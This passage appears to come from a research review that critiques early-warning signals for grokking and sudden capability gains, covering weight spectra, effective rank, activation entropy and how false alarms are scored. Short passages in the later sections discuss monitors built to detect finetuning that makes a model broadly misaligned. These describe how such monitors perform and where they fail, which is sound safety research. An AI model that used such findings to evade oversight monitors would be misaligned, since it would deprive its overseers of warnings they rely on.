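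Han and colleagues then changed each property directly. When they prevented an image classifier from clustering its activations, it generalized as well as before. When they rewarded sharp solutions, models generalized late, even image classifiers and language models that don't normally grok. They call relative flatness "potentially necessary", which is fair because a delay is weaker evidence of necessity than a failure to generalize at all.

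The reward for sharpness may also have delayed learning by discouraging confident predictions, whether or not flatness matters for generalization. With the usual classification loss, the curvature in the final layer depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to an answer. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so a network can increase the reward by keeping its probabilities away from 0 and 1.

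Tuci and colleagues also found that the Hessian spectrum changed at the same time as grokking in small attention-free networks learning addition modulo 97. Their own whole-spectrum measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy more consistently across settings than the sharpness or the Hessian trace did.

After grokking, networks can become sharper, as measured by the Hessian trace, and still generalize. In the 100-seed experiment on addition modulo 53, the trace began to rise again once training and validation accuracy had leveled off, while the LLC kept falling to a plateau. A network with a high trace may therefore already have grokked, and treating the later rise as a sign of trouble would have caused a false alarm.

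## Small-task experiments on weight spectra and rank

A network can lose its ability to generalize after it has grokked, which Prakash and Martin (2025) call "anti-grokking" in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*. They found this by training a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for ten million steps, or about two million passes over the data. Test accuracy began to climb steeply after roughly 100,000 steps, peaked at around one million, and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

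In 2026, Prakash and Martin added an experiment with a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97 percent after grokking and 68 percent after the collapse. They describe both networks as falling to chance accuracy, but chance is 10 percent for the digits and less than 1 percent for the addition.

The digit network is an artificial case because Prakash and Martin multiplied its initial weights by 8. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that researchers get networks to grok outside algorithmic tasks by greatly enlarging the initial weights. Known studies that train without enlarging the weights report ordinary generalization.

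### Tail exponents and correlation traps

Prakash and Martin computed the tail exponent α and the number of correlation traps with Martin's own tool, WeightWatcher, so replication by another group would be especially valuable.

| Statistic | Before grokking | Peak test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
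| Digits: traps in second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition: average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition: average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the digit network, α fell throughout training and ended well below the theory's critical value of 2. In the addition network, it fell to 2 and then rose almost to its starting value, so α alone was not enough to distinguish a collapsed network from one that had yet to grok.

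The α values of individual layers in the addition network are an even bigger problem for the theory. At peak accuracy, four of the eight layers had an α between 1.56 and 1.92. After the collapse, the lowest α in any layer was 3.17. An alarm for values below 2 would therefore have flagged half the layers when the network was generalizing best and none after it failed. Prakash and Martin warn that the traps may have made α unreliable after the collapse.

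Traps were more consistent. Both networks had none until the collapse and several afterward. In the digit network, Prakash and Martin connect some traps to memorized examples. The strongest input direction of the first layer looked like noise before grokking, a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and a figure 8 after the collapse.

The evidence that either statistic gives advance warning is weak. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that the drop of α below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the fall in accuracy. In the 2026 version, they report the same values of α for the digit network but write that the drop came "just after" the fall. They still describe α as an early warning of the collapse, although by the 2026 timing it lags the fall in accuracy.

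They report that the traps appeared right at the onset of the collapse, which makes the traps a coincident signal. A plot labeled as showing the second layer right before the collapse already contains a single large trap, which hints at a lead. However, they date the plot only to somewhere after one million steps, which is also when test accuracy peaked, so it does not establish a lead time.

Traps can also appear without a serious failure. When Prakash and Martin trained the digit network with a little weight decay, its accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak, but it developed two traps in the first layer and one in the second. Treating any trap as a warning would therefore have flagged this run too. A higher threshold might have avoided that, but it might also have missed some collapses, because the number of first-layer traps varied widely among the collapsed networks (mean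 7.5, standard deviation 5.6).

### Spectral entropy of the activations

The strongest claim of an early signal in these experiments is about activations, not weights. Truong and colleagues tracked the normalized spectral entropy of the activations in ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97. It started at about 0.78 and declined until the networks grokked, on average at step 14,360. They report that in every run it fell below a critical value of 0.609 before grokking, by an average of 1,020 steps.

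These two numbers come from different rules. The average entropy at the moment of grokking is 0.609, so not every run can reach that level beforehand. In a separate set of five runs, the entropy at grokking ranged from 0.555 to 0.654 and was still above 0.609 in three of them.

The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a rule that raises an alarm when entropy falls quickly, by more than 0.05 within five measurements (1,000 steps). The alarm came before grokking in all ten runs, but Truong and colleagues date grokking to 99 percent test accuracy, a strict definition that makes it easier for the alarm to come first.

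On a second task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the average entropy at grokking was 0.655, and the alarm came early in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues explain that these networks grokked after only about 4,400 steps, too fast for a rule that uses windows of 1,000 steps.

They also fitted a formula for the time left until grokking:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65.

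At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before grokking. It explains 54 percent of the variation in the remaining time. It gives no prediction once entropy is below 0.609, although some of the networks fell below that value before they grokked.

Truong and colleagues measured their headline error of 4.1 percent one step before grokking, when predicting that the network is about to grok would be more accurate. Even if "one step" means one 200-step measurement interval, that prediction would be off by only 1.4 percent of the average grokking time. Their other error figures are more informative. The median relative error was 21 percent, and the 95 percent interval for a single run was about 6,000 steps in either direction, which is wide for networks that grok at around step 14,000.

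Entropy can also collapse without grokking. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without attention, on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

Their explanation is that entropy measures how concentrated the activations are, not whether that concentration is useful. In the transformers, the strongest directions of the activations matched the waves that solve modular addition more closely as entropy fell, with a correlation of −0.82. In the MLP, the match stayed close to zero. Checking the match would have exposed the false alarm, but this requires already knowing the form of the solution.

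### Blocking the fall in entropy

To test whether the fall in entropy causes grokking, Truong and colleagues mixed the activations of different examples during training. Each example kept 90 percent of its own activations and received 10 percent of another example's. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps.

Mixing could also have changed the norm of the weights, so they repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to follow the norm from normal training. The delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 networks grokked. A change in the norm therefore does not explain the delay.

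It is less clear that entropy explains the delay in grokking. If the other example is chosen at random, mixing multiplies the covariance matrix of the activations by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so mixing itself does not change their shares of the total or the entropy. But mixing makes the task harder, because the network has to answer from partly wrong activations, and slower learning could delay both the fall in entropy and grokking.

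All ten networks in the first mixing experiment eventually grokked. Either mixing only delayed the entropy collapse, or the networks grokked without one, which would mean that grokking does not require it. A cleaner test would change the spectrum of the activations while preserving the information about each example.

### Concentration of the weight trajectory

Xu describes grokking as the weights traveling along a narrow channel before they escape, which suggests another statistic. One can save the attention weights at regular intervals, subtract the initial weights from each copy, and calculate how much of the variation among the copies lies along a single direction. A high share means training has moved the weights along nearly a straight line.

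In modular arithmetic, Xu found that one direction accounted for 68 to 83 percent of the variation in the weight trajectories. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports 90 to 97 percent for networks that learned several tasks at once. A random walk in a very large number of dimensions also has about 61 percent of its variation along one direction, so these figures are less striking than they look. But Xu compared the trajectories with random walks and found a difference far larger than chance would explain.

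The proposed warning is a reversal, in which the share peaks and starts to fall before grokking. In one run on the bracket-matching task (Dyck), the share peaked at step 600 and the network grokked at step 2,900, which Xu counts as a lead of 2,300 steps. The same network grokked at step 600 by Xu's looser definition, which requires only 95 percent accuracy, so under that definition the peak gave no lead.

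On SCAN, the command-translation task, the share kept rising through grokking and afterward, without reversing. Xu's later summary lists modular arithmetic alongside Dyck as a task where the reversal comes before grokking. But in the original paper on modular arithmetic, Xu describes the concentration as increasing over training, so that case is less clear than the summary suggests.

Xu also looked for signals in the singular values of the attention matrices. In modular arithmetic, the two largest became almost equal before grokking, and then one became dominant. In one addition run, they were closest at step 1,700, one was dominant by step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100. Near-equality is a poor warning sign, however, because the largest singular values of a randomly initialized matrix are already close. On Dyck, the top three were 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34 before training, and they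 stayed close in networks that never grokked. A single value becoming dominant is more distinctive, but on Dyck and SCAN this happened only after grokking.

A related statistic describes the latest weight updates rather than the weights. Xu built a matrix comparing the last ten updates and measured the gap between its second and third largest eigenvalues. In modular arithmetic, this gap shrank before all 12 cases of grokking, by a factor of 40 on average. Without weight decay, it shrank in only one of 12 runs.

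Xu measured each decline up to the step at which the network grokked, so the factor of 40 includes change during the transition itself. The gap depends on the squared size of the updates. If every update became six times smaller, the gap would shrink by a factor of 36 without any change in structure, so update size is an obvious, simpler explanation for the decline. Because the comparison runs had no weight decay, the statistic may also reflect weight decay rather than the approach of grokking.

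### Effective rank falls late

Several studies report that networks use fewer directions once they generalize, but they disagree about when this change happens. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in modular addition, effective rank falls at the same time as the network generalizes. This also happens without weight decay when 90 percent of the data is available for training.

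The best evidence on timing comes from Mehendale and Chopra's *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026). They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Every network had memorized its training data by the first checkpoint, but test accuracy reached 95 percent between step 6,500 and step 21,000, depending on the network. The effective rank of the matrix leading into the network's middle layer fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 percent, however late that was. They held out fifteen of the seeds until they had settled on the measure, and those showed the same pattern.

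They also report that the rank fell by 15 to 23 percent in seven networks that memorized but never grokked, and by about 60 percent in those that grokked. A threshold of a 30 percent drop would have separated the two groups perfectly, but the networks that grokked usually crossed it after their test accuracy had risen.

Mehendale and Chopra found that grokking in an MLP had almost no connection to the size of the drop in rank. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 barely changed when the network grokked, but it reduced the later drop in effective rank from 14.9 percent to 0.5 percent. An alarm based on rank would have missed the transition at a weight decay of 0.1.

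Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found an even longer lag in the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a list of activations. In MLPs, the embedding's effective rank took at least 10,000 steps after grokking to settle. Two networks had similar effective ranks at the transition, 48 and 46, but the first ended at about 12, while the second, which never fully generalized, ended at 42.

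Truong looks for the settling point only after grokking, so the lag can never be negative. The share of the drop completed by the time the network groks is a better indicator of a possible warning. It was 66 percent in the MLP and 87 percent in a standard transformer, but only 25 percent in the same transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size. The rank of the embedding may therefore give some warning in certain architectures, even though the rank of the matrix that Mehendale and Chopra studied does not. To establish a lead, researchers would have to measure when the drop starts and how often it occurs in networks that never grok.

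### Forcing the rank down

If low rank caused grokking, forcing the rank down early should speed up grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing a weight matrix with the product of two narrower ones, which caps its rank.

Writing a matrix as a product changes how it learns even when its rank isn't capped, so each capped network had a control that used a full-rank product. Capping the matrix leading into the middle layer at 32, 24 or 16 directions never made grokking start earlier on average, although the finished network needs only about 13. Capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking. Without the full-rank control, the results would have wrongly suggested that low rank speeds up grokking.

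Other researchers have induced grokking with related penalties. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured a network's complexity by how far they could compress its weights. Complexity peaked during memorization and fell during generalization. They also designed a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that discourages complex solutions. They found that it caused grokking and led to simpler networks than weight decay alone. Truong and colleagues explain that it penalizes the spectral entropy of the weight matrices.

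*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes a similar effect for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The task was to reconstruct a low-rank matrix. With a weak nuclear-norm penalty, the model overfitted first and generalized much later. With ordinary weight decay, its test error also dropped sharply, but it did not truly generalize, so a detector of sudden improvement could have misclassified the drop as grokking.

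Mehendale and Chopra obtained the opposite result when they applied a nuclear-norm penalty to their MLP before it grokked, which delayed the onset of grokking. The difference in tasks may explain this. A penalty on rank favors the correct solution when that solution is a low-rank matrix. But their MLP's effective rank was still rising slightly as it learned to generalize, so the penalty may have opposed an increase in rank that the network needed.

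A successful regularizer shows that pressure toward a simpler spectrum can help a network generalize, but not that the spectrum becomes simpler before the network generalizes without that pressure. *Deep Grokking* (2024) links generalization in deeper networks to a drop in the rank of their activations, but it also doesn't establish that the drop comes first.

### Comparison with the weight norm

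The weight norm takes less compute to measure than any of these statistics, but it has no fixed relationship to grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that their modular-addition transformer did not grok without weight decay, which pulls the norm down. But Prakash and Martin's digit network grokked without weight decay while its norm kept rising. Truong cites a finding by Golwala that the norm consistently lags the transition, so it may not be a good early signal of grokking.

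Prakash and Martin reject the norm as a signal of late generalization collapse because it rises throughout their main run and does not mark the separate phases. But in a follow-up experiment where they multiplied the initial weights by 4 instead of 8, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 after it, and 27.6 during the collapse. That 64 percent increase after a long flat stretch is an obvious signal. The trap count also rose over these phases, from zero to about 4.6 per layer, but it would be worth the extra computation only if it rose earlier than the norm.

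Truong and colleagues found that the entropy of the activations predicted the time left until grokking better than the norm did. They fitted the same type of forecasting formula to several predictors. The distance of the entropy from 0.609 explained 51 percent of the variation in the time left, compared with 7 percent for the norm. This comparison gives entropy an advantage, because 0.609 is its average value at grokking in the same runs, and they gave the norm no reference value. But entropy without a reference value still explained 38 percent.

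They did not test the simplest predictor, the number of steps already taken. In their separate set of five runs, the networks grokked between steps 9,200 and 26,500, and a straight line fitted to elapsed steps would explain only about 12 percent of the variation in the time left. Entropy therefore carries information about that time that neither the norm nor the step count provides, at least for this one type of transformer.

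For effective rank, the comparison is reversed. Mehendale and Chopra continued training MLPs that had already generalized, using different values of ε, a tiny constant that keeps the AdamW optimizer from dividing by zero.

| Setting | Norm of first layer | Effective rank of first layer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 726 | 115.1 |
| ε = 10⁻⁶ | 658 | 117.8 |
| ε = 10⁻⁷ | 775 | 114.8 |
| ε = 10⁻⁸ | 1,040 | 104.8 |
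| ε = 10⁻⁹ | 1,582 | 94.7 |

The networks had already learned the task before this experiment began, but their effective rank still rose or fell depending on an optimizer constant that few engineers would think to record. The norm changed every time the rank did, and by much more. The largest norm was 140 percent greater than the smallest, and the rank at the largest norm was 20 percent lower. Someone monitoring the rank would have learned nothing beyond what the norm already showed, and could have mistaken the effect of an optimizer setting for a new stage of learning.

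## Forecasting tests that count false alarms

Most published lead times for grokking come from runs that grokked, with few failed runs for comparison. A few studies fix an alarm rule and count both its misses and its false alarms. Their main alarms use a network's outputs, attention or activations rather than its weights, so they provide little direct evidence about weight statistics. But they show what a fair test involves and how much worse a promising signal can perform in one.

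### Oscillations in the early loss

An early attempt at forecasting used only the training loss. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They asked whether the energy of oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps predicts which networks will have generalized by step 10,000. They call this measure a "spectral signature", but "spectral" refers here to the frequencies in the loss curve, not to singular values.

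Their main evidence is two similar-looking heat maps, one of early oscillation and one of final accuracy. They set no threshold for how much oscillation predicts generalization, so there are no hits or false alarms to count. Each cell also has a different learning rate or weight decay, and these settings affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalizing. An engineer knows the settings before training starts, so a forecast from oscillations is useful only if it is better than one from the settings alone. Training many networks with the same settings and different random seeds would test whether the oscillations add any information.

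### An alarm scored on 17 runs

Wang and colleagues went much further, with a fixed rule and a set of fresh seeds to test it on. Their alarm measures how badly a linear model describes the recent changes in a network's outputs:

1. Every two steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples.
2. Summarize the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.
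3. Join several successive sets of quantiles into one long list, so that each list contains some recent history.
4. Over a window of 500 steps, find the matrix that best turns each list into the next one, and keep only its leading components.
5. Start from the first list in the window, apply the reduced matrix repeatedly, and compare the predicted path with the real one.

The result is the residual,

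residual = √(Σ‖actual − predicted‖²) / √(Σ‖actual‖²),

which is zero if the linear model reproduces the window perfectly. The idea is that a network in a steady phase changes in a regular way, and that a reorganization breaks the pattern. The calculation needs no test data.

The test set contained 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Wang and colleagues left out the runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalized too early to count as grokking. They report three rules that each compare the residual with the run's own baseline.

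| Rule | Grokking runs caught in time | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window above 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Two windows in a row above 10 times baseline (chosen rule) | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| One window above 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

Because there were so few runs, the 95 percent intervals for the chosen rule are very wide. They are 28 to 99.5 percent for the hit rate, 21 to 79 percent for the false-alarm rate, and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead.

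The AUROC of about 0.93 looks much better than six false alarms in twelve non-grokking runs. It means that the score correctly ranked 56 of the 60 possible pairs of a grokking and a non-grokking run, but it ignores when the alarm came. The published medians and intervals imply that the alarm came 142, 574, about 1,560 and 2,426 steps early in the four hits, and 226 steps late in the fifth grokking run. The rule counts the late alarm as a miss, but it can still raise the AUROC.

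On a second set of seeds, the same rule raised no alarms, although 5 of the 16 runs grokked. Pooling the two sets gives 4 hits in 10 and 6 false alarms in 23. Wang and colleagues report this as sensitivity to the choice of seeds and don't claim to have calibrated the threshold.

Another problem is that the comparison runs differ from the grokking runs in weight decay. By the paper's counts, ten runs grokked across the two sets, including all nine with a weight decay of 1. Anyone could have identified those nine from the weight-decay setting before training started, without a false alarm. Weight decay acts directly on the weight norm, which probably also explains why the norm separated the runs so well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on a similar pool. The highest residual in each run, scored in the same way, had an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing.

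The norm did worse than the residual at timing. Wang and colleagues set each signal's threshold for a 50 percent false-alarm rate on the second set of seeds. At those thresholds, the residual raised an alarm in 3 of the 4 grokking runs in the first set, with a median lead of about 274 steps, and the norm raised none. Wang and colleagues caution that a fair comparison would need thresholds tuned separately to each signal.

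Some of the alarms counted as false may also have been correct but very early. Training stopped at 6,000 steps, and some networks without weight decay generalize only after more than 500,000. An alarm that early is useless to an operator, but it is a different kind of error from an alarm in a network that can never generalize.

### Forecasting when a network learns to copy

A cleaner design keeps the settings fixed and creates runs in which the ability cannot appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) does this for induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. For example, after "violet lamp" has appeared once, a network with this ability predicts "lamp" when "violet" appears again. Transformers typically do this with two attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. A head in an early layer copies information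 about the previous token into each position, and a head in a later layer uses that information to find the token that followed "violet" last time.

The early head tends to form first, so Howe used it as the alarm. The alarm goes off when a score for how strongly any first-layer head attends to the previous token reaches 0.10. The event is the step at which the network's advantage in predicting repeated text is at least 2 nats for two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats is a roughly sevenfold increase in the probability of the right token.

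Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm preceded induction in all 30, by a median of 975 steps, and the networks triggered it in nearly the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977).

The training loss gave an equally good ranking but a median lead of only 50 steps. Howe picked the best threshold for the loss rule in hindsight. The loss would have crossed a higher threshold sooner, perhaps with a worse ranking, so the full trade-off between lead and accuracy would be more informative than this one point. Still, the result shows why a correlation is not enough, since a rule can rank runs perfectly by detecting each event as it happens.

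### Calibrated intervals and blind tests

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast using split-conformal calibration, which sets the width of an interval from past errors, in this case those from 15 of the runs. For 90 percent coverage with 15 runs, the method uses the largest error, which was 150 steps. The ability is therefore forecast to arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. If a new run resembles the calibration runs, there is at least a 15 in 16 chance that its error will be no larger than the largest of the 15 calibration errors.

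The intervals covered all 15 remaining runs. Howe then froze the rule, recorded it in a public code repository, and trained new networks. The forecast covered all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. Each test also included three new runs without the ability, and none raised a false alarm. No outside body held the registrations, but publishing the rule before the runs existed is a far stronger safeguard than most work on grokking offers.

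The alarm failed a harder test. In the first language, looking at the previous token helped only with copying. Howe designed a second language in which it also helped with ordinary prediction, and trained ten networks that had no way to learn induction. All ten raised false alarms. The repaired rule also requires slight copying behavior at the same evaluation, so the alarm now includes a behavioral test of the ability it is supposed to forecast. It gave no false alarms in those ten runs and a median lead of 1,900 steps in ten networks that did acquire the ability.

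The fixed delay also failed, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 percent of the way to the event, so Howe switched to a proportional delay, predicting that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The event fell within this range in all five runs at a new learning rate.

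But the proportional rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts an event between steps 6,105 and 7,480, an interval of 1,375 steps instead of 300. All 30 original networks acquired induction within 1,750 steps of one another, so predicting before training that a network would acquire it at about the same time as the others would have been nearly as precise. The proportional rule is more useful when the settings change and no earlier runs show when to expect the event.

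Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified" because there were no false alarms in 33 runs in which the ability could not form. That count does not guarantee the rate. If the true rate were 8.7 percent, 33 runs would still produce no false alarms one time in twenty. For the ten runs in the second language alone, the same calculation allows a rate of up to 26 percent.

### Two spectral alarms

The part of Howe's work closest to weight statistics ultimately failed. It used 466 runs of modular arithmetic and digit classification, many of which included interventions, such as holding the weight norm fixed, that altered the timing of grokking. One family of spectral probes needed no labels, and the best probe in that family had a lead of 34,200 steps in the first validation.

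Howe then registered a confirmation test and trained new networks. The probe raised false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure and could not generalize. Looking at individual runs, Howe found that the probe was largely detecting the interventions. The weight-decay setting posed the same problem in the 17-run test. If a treatment changes both the spectrum and the time of grokking, the spectrum will seem to predict grokking even if it only distinguishes treated runs from untreated ones.

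Other signals failed in related ways. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5 percent or less, because networks that could never generalize appeared to make more progress than successful networks did before grokking. On the digits, a forecaster with several inputs predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead, but it failed when interventions changed the usual relationship between the norm and grokking. These interventions disrupted the same inputs that had kept false alarms low.

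Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed another spectral alarm in 2026. They record the losses on a set of probe examples over a sliding window of training steps and compute the covariance matrix of those losses. Their main indicator, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues. Suppose there are four examples, each with a loss variance of 1. If the losses vary independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the heat capacity is 0. If they rise and fall together, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the heat capacity is 3. A new skill should affect many examples at once, so the losses may start to move together before the skill works.

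Hennick and Corlouer report early signals in deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and finetuning that makes a model broadly misaligned. Howe objects that they give no lead times, calibration, or false-alarm rates, and don't compare their signals with simpler ones. The objection is serious because Hennick and Corlouer chose settings where they already knew a transition would occur.

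One test could check whether a change in learning rate or an ordinary loss spike sets off a false alarm, because doubling the size of every fluctuation multiplies the heat capacity by 16 without making the losses any more coordinated. A second could compare the heat capacity with the variance of the logged average loss, which also rises when losses begin to move together, from 0.25 to 1 in the example with four losses. The heat capacity should have an advantage if only a small group of examples is involved, since the average would dilute their movement. Hennick and Corlouer stress that the choice of probe examples determines which changes the method can detect.

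### A direct score for weight changes

Nghiem and colleagues provide one of the few scored tests of a statistic computed from weights. They used an activation monitor to detect broad misbehavior during finetuning, and included the size of the weight update as a baseline. Of 468 checkpoints from datasets not used for calibration, 217 were dangerous by their behavioral test.

A test using a single number for the size of the update missed 50.2 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16.7 percent of the safe ones. Using the training loss gave similar results, with errors of 47 and 15.9 percent. Keeping a separate number for each layer reduced the errors to 17.1 and 10.8 percent, so the pattern across layers carries much more information than the total. The activation monitor was still much more accurate, with errors of 1.8 and 2.0 percent.

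Even the activation monitor gave little advance notice. It raised only 4 alarms before misbehavior crossed the set level and 16 at the crossing, and the median lead over all 24 dangerous runs was zero steps.

### When transitions are rare

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be genuine. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of genuine alarms is

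*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In the 17-run test, 4 of the chosen rule's 10 alarms were genuine, or 40 percent. If only 2 percent of runs had a transition and the error rates stayed the same, the genuine share would be 0.016/(0.016 + 0.49), or about 3 percent. The next table applies the formula to this rule and the other scored alarms. Following each study, the first row counts runs and the rest count checkpoints.

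| Alarm | Genuine at a base rate of 29% | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of Wang and colleagues | 40% | 8% | 3% |
| Update size, one number | 55% | 14% | 6% |
| Update size, per layer | 76% | 29% | 14% |
| Activation monitor of Nghiem and colleagues | 95% | 72% | 50% |

Even the activation monitor, with false-positive and false-negative rates of about 2 percent, would raise about as many false alarms as true ones at a base rate of 2 percent.

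An alarm should multiply the operator's odds of a transition by *h*/*f*. For Wang and colleagues' chosen rule, this ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Raising the threshold to that of their strictest rule halved both hits and false alarms, so the ratio stayed at 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 and each alarm was no more trustworthy. For their loosest rule, the ratio is only 1.09, so an alarm provides almost no evidence of a transition.

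At a base rate of 2 percent, a monitor with a hit rate of 80 percent would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6 percent for half of its alarms to be genuine. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 182 runs without a transition, with no false alarms in any of them. The test by Wang and colleagues had 12 non-grokking runs and Howe's had 33, which are far too few.

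### Many layers and many steps

False alarms also accumulate with the number of checks. If each check has a probability *q* of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one in *N* checks is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Suppose a researcher computes the tail exponent α for 8 layers at 100 checkpoints and uses a threshold that a layer crosses by chance 1 percent of the time. Those 800 checks would produce eight false alarms on average, with a 99.97 percent chance of at least one. A language model with 32 layers of 7 weight matrices each has 224 matrices. Over 1,000 checkpoints, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check would produce about 224 false alarms.

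A longer run also has more chances to produce a false alarm. Wang and colleagues' non-grokking runs each contain 12 windows, or 11 pairs of neighboring windows, and half of the runs raised an alarm. If the risk per pair stays constant, a run twice as long would raise a false alarm about 77 percent of the time, and a run ten times as long almost always would. A false-alarm rate per run is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the run.

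Successive checks are correlated because a weight matrix changes little from one checkpoint to the next. This makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than the formula gives, but it also weakens the common remedy of requiring two crossings in a row. That requirement would cut a 1 percent false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent if checks were independent, but only to 0.5 percent if half of all false crossings were followed by another.

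A better approach is to apply the entire monitor, across all layers and checkpoints, to many training runs without a transition and record the most extreme value from each. A threshold that only 5 percent of those runs exceed has a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent per run, however strongly the checks depend on one another. The threshold applies only to training runs of the same length and kind.

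Trying many statistics causes the same problem for the study as a whole. With 5 grokking and 12 non-grokking runs, a useless statistic has an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The best of 20 independent useless statistics would typically reach about 0.8. A researcher who tests many spectral measures and reports the best one needs to confirm it on new runs, as Howe's failed probe illustrates.

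### Studying only the runs that grok

These errors don't show up in a study that includes only successful runs. Suppose an alarm unrelated to grokking sounds by chance in 10 percent of 500-step windows. If every network in the study groks at step 15,000, the alarm will sound before grokking in 96 percent of them, with an average lead of more than 10,000 steps. It would sound just as often over 15,000 steps in networks that never grok, but the study includes no such networks.

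*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) tests an alarm based on how far apart a network's activations for different answers are, relative to the spread among activations for the same answer. The alarm preceded grokking by an average of 950 steps in eight runs, but all eight runs grokked, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The measure uses labeled examples kept out of training, and Golwala does not compare it with the loss on those examples, which would be the natural baseline.

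The weight norm lagged grokking in all eight of these runs, by 200 to 900 steps. But in a single run on a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the norm crossed its alarm threshold 12,600 steps before the network grokked. The norm therefore does not always lag, but one run is not enough to establish that the early crossing was a real warning.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, analyzed 70 runs on three tasks, all with a clear plateau followed by a fairly sharp rise in test accuracy. They selected these runs to measure how brief changes in weight decay shift the time of generalization, which requires runs that generalize. The same runs would be a poor test of an alarm, because false alarms can't be counted without runs that never grok. An alarm with the error rates of Wang and colleagues would catch about 56 of the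 70, but readers couldn't tell from these data that it also sounds in half of the runs that never grok.

In ecology, Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this mistake to that of a prosecutor who shows that an innocent person would rarely match the evidence, and wrongly concludes that a person who matches is rarely innocent. Similarly, a high chance of an alarm before a known transition does not imply a high chance of a transition after an alarm. In their simulated populations, the usual warning statistics were biased before chance collapses. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching tipping point avoided this bias, though they warn that the method is not immune to it. Their related paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), plots hits against false alarms to check whether the data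 can support a warning at all, and finds that reliable detection can be difficult even under ideal conditions.

Replicated experiments avoid the problem, as Boettiger and Hastings note, but a company usually trains a large language model only once. Howe suggests creating the comparison runs by removing from the training data whatever the ability depends on. This works for a named ability such as induction, but it is much harder for a general statistic meant to reveal unknown abilities, because nobody knows what to remove. A large model is also probably learning something new at most points in training, so almost any alarm can be matched afterward to some change in behavior.

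## Comparisons between finished models

Anyone can download hundreds of finished models, but few developers publish training checkpoints. Much of the evidence on weight and curvature statistics therefore comes from comparing finished models. Researchers compute a statistic once for each model and check whether it ranks the models by quality, usually measured by test accuracy or the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy).

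Such a ranking doesn't show when a statistic changes during training. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, for example, effective rank fell too late to warn of grokking, but a comparison of the finished networks would have made it look like an excellent sign.

Finished models also differ in ways that checkpoints from one run do not, such as depth and width. If deeper networks are more accurate and also have a lower tail exponent α, then α will predict accuracy across models even if the two are unrelated at any given depth. Comparing finished models can also miss a useful signal, because a statistic that jumps before a transition and then returns to normal would look useless by the end of training. These comparisons can show which values good models have, which matters for any alarm with a fixed threshold, such as an α of 2.

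### Public models ranked by their weights

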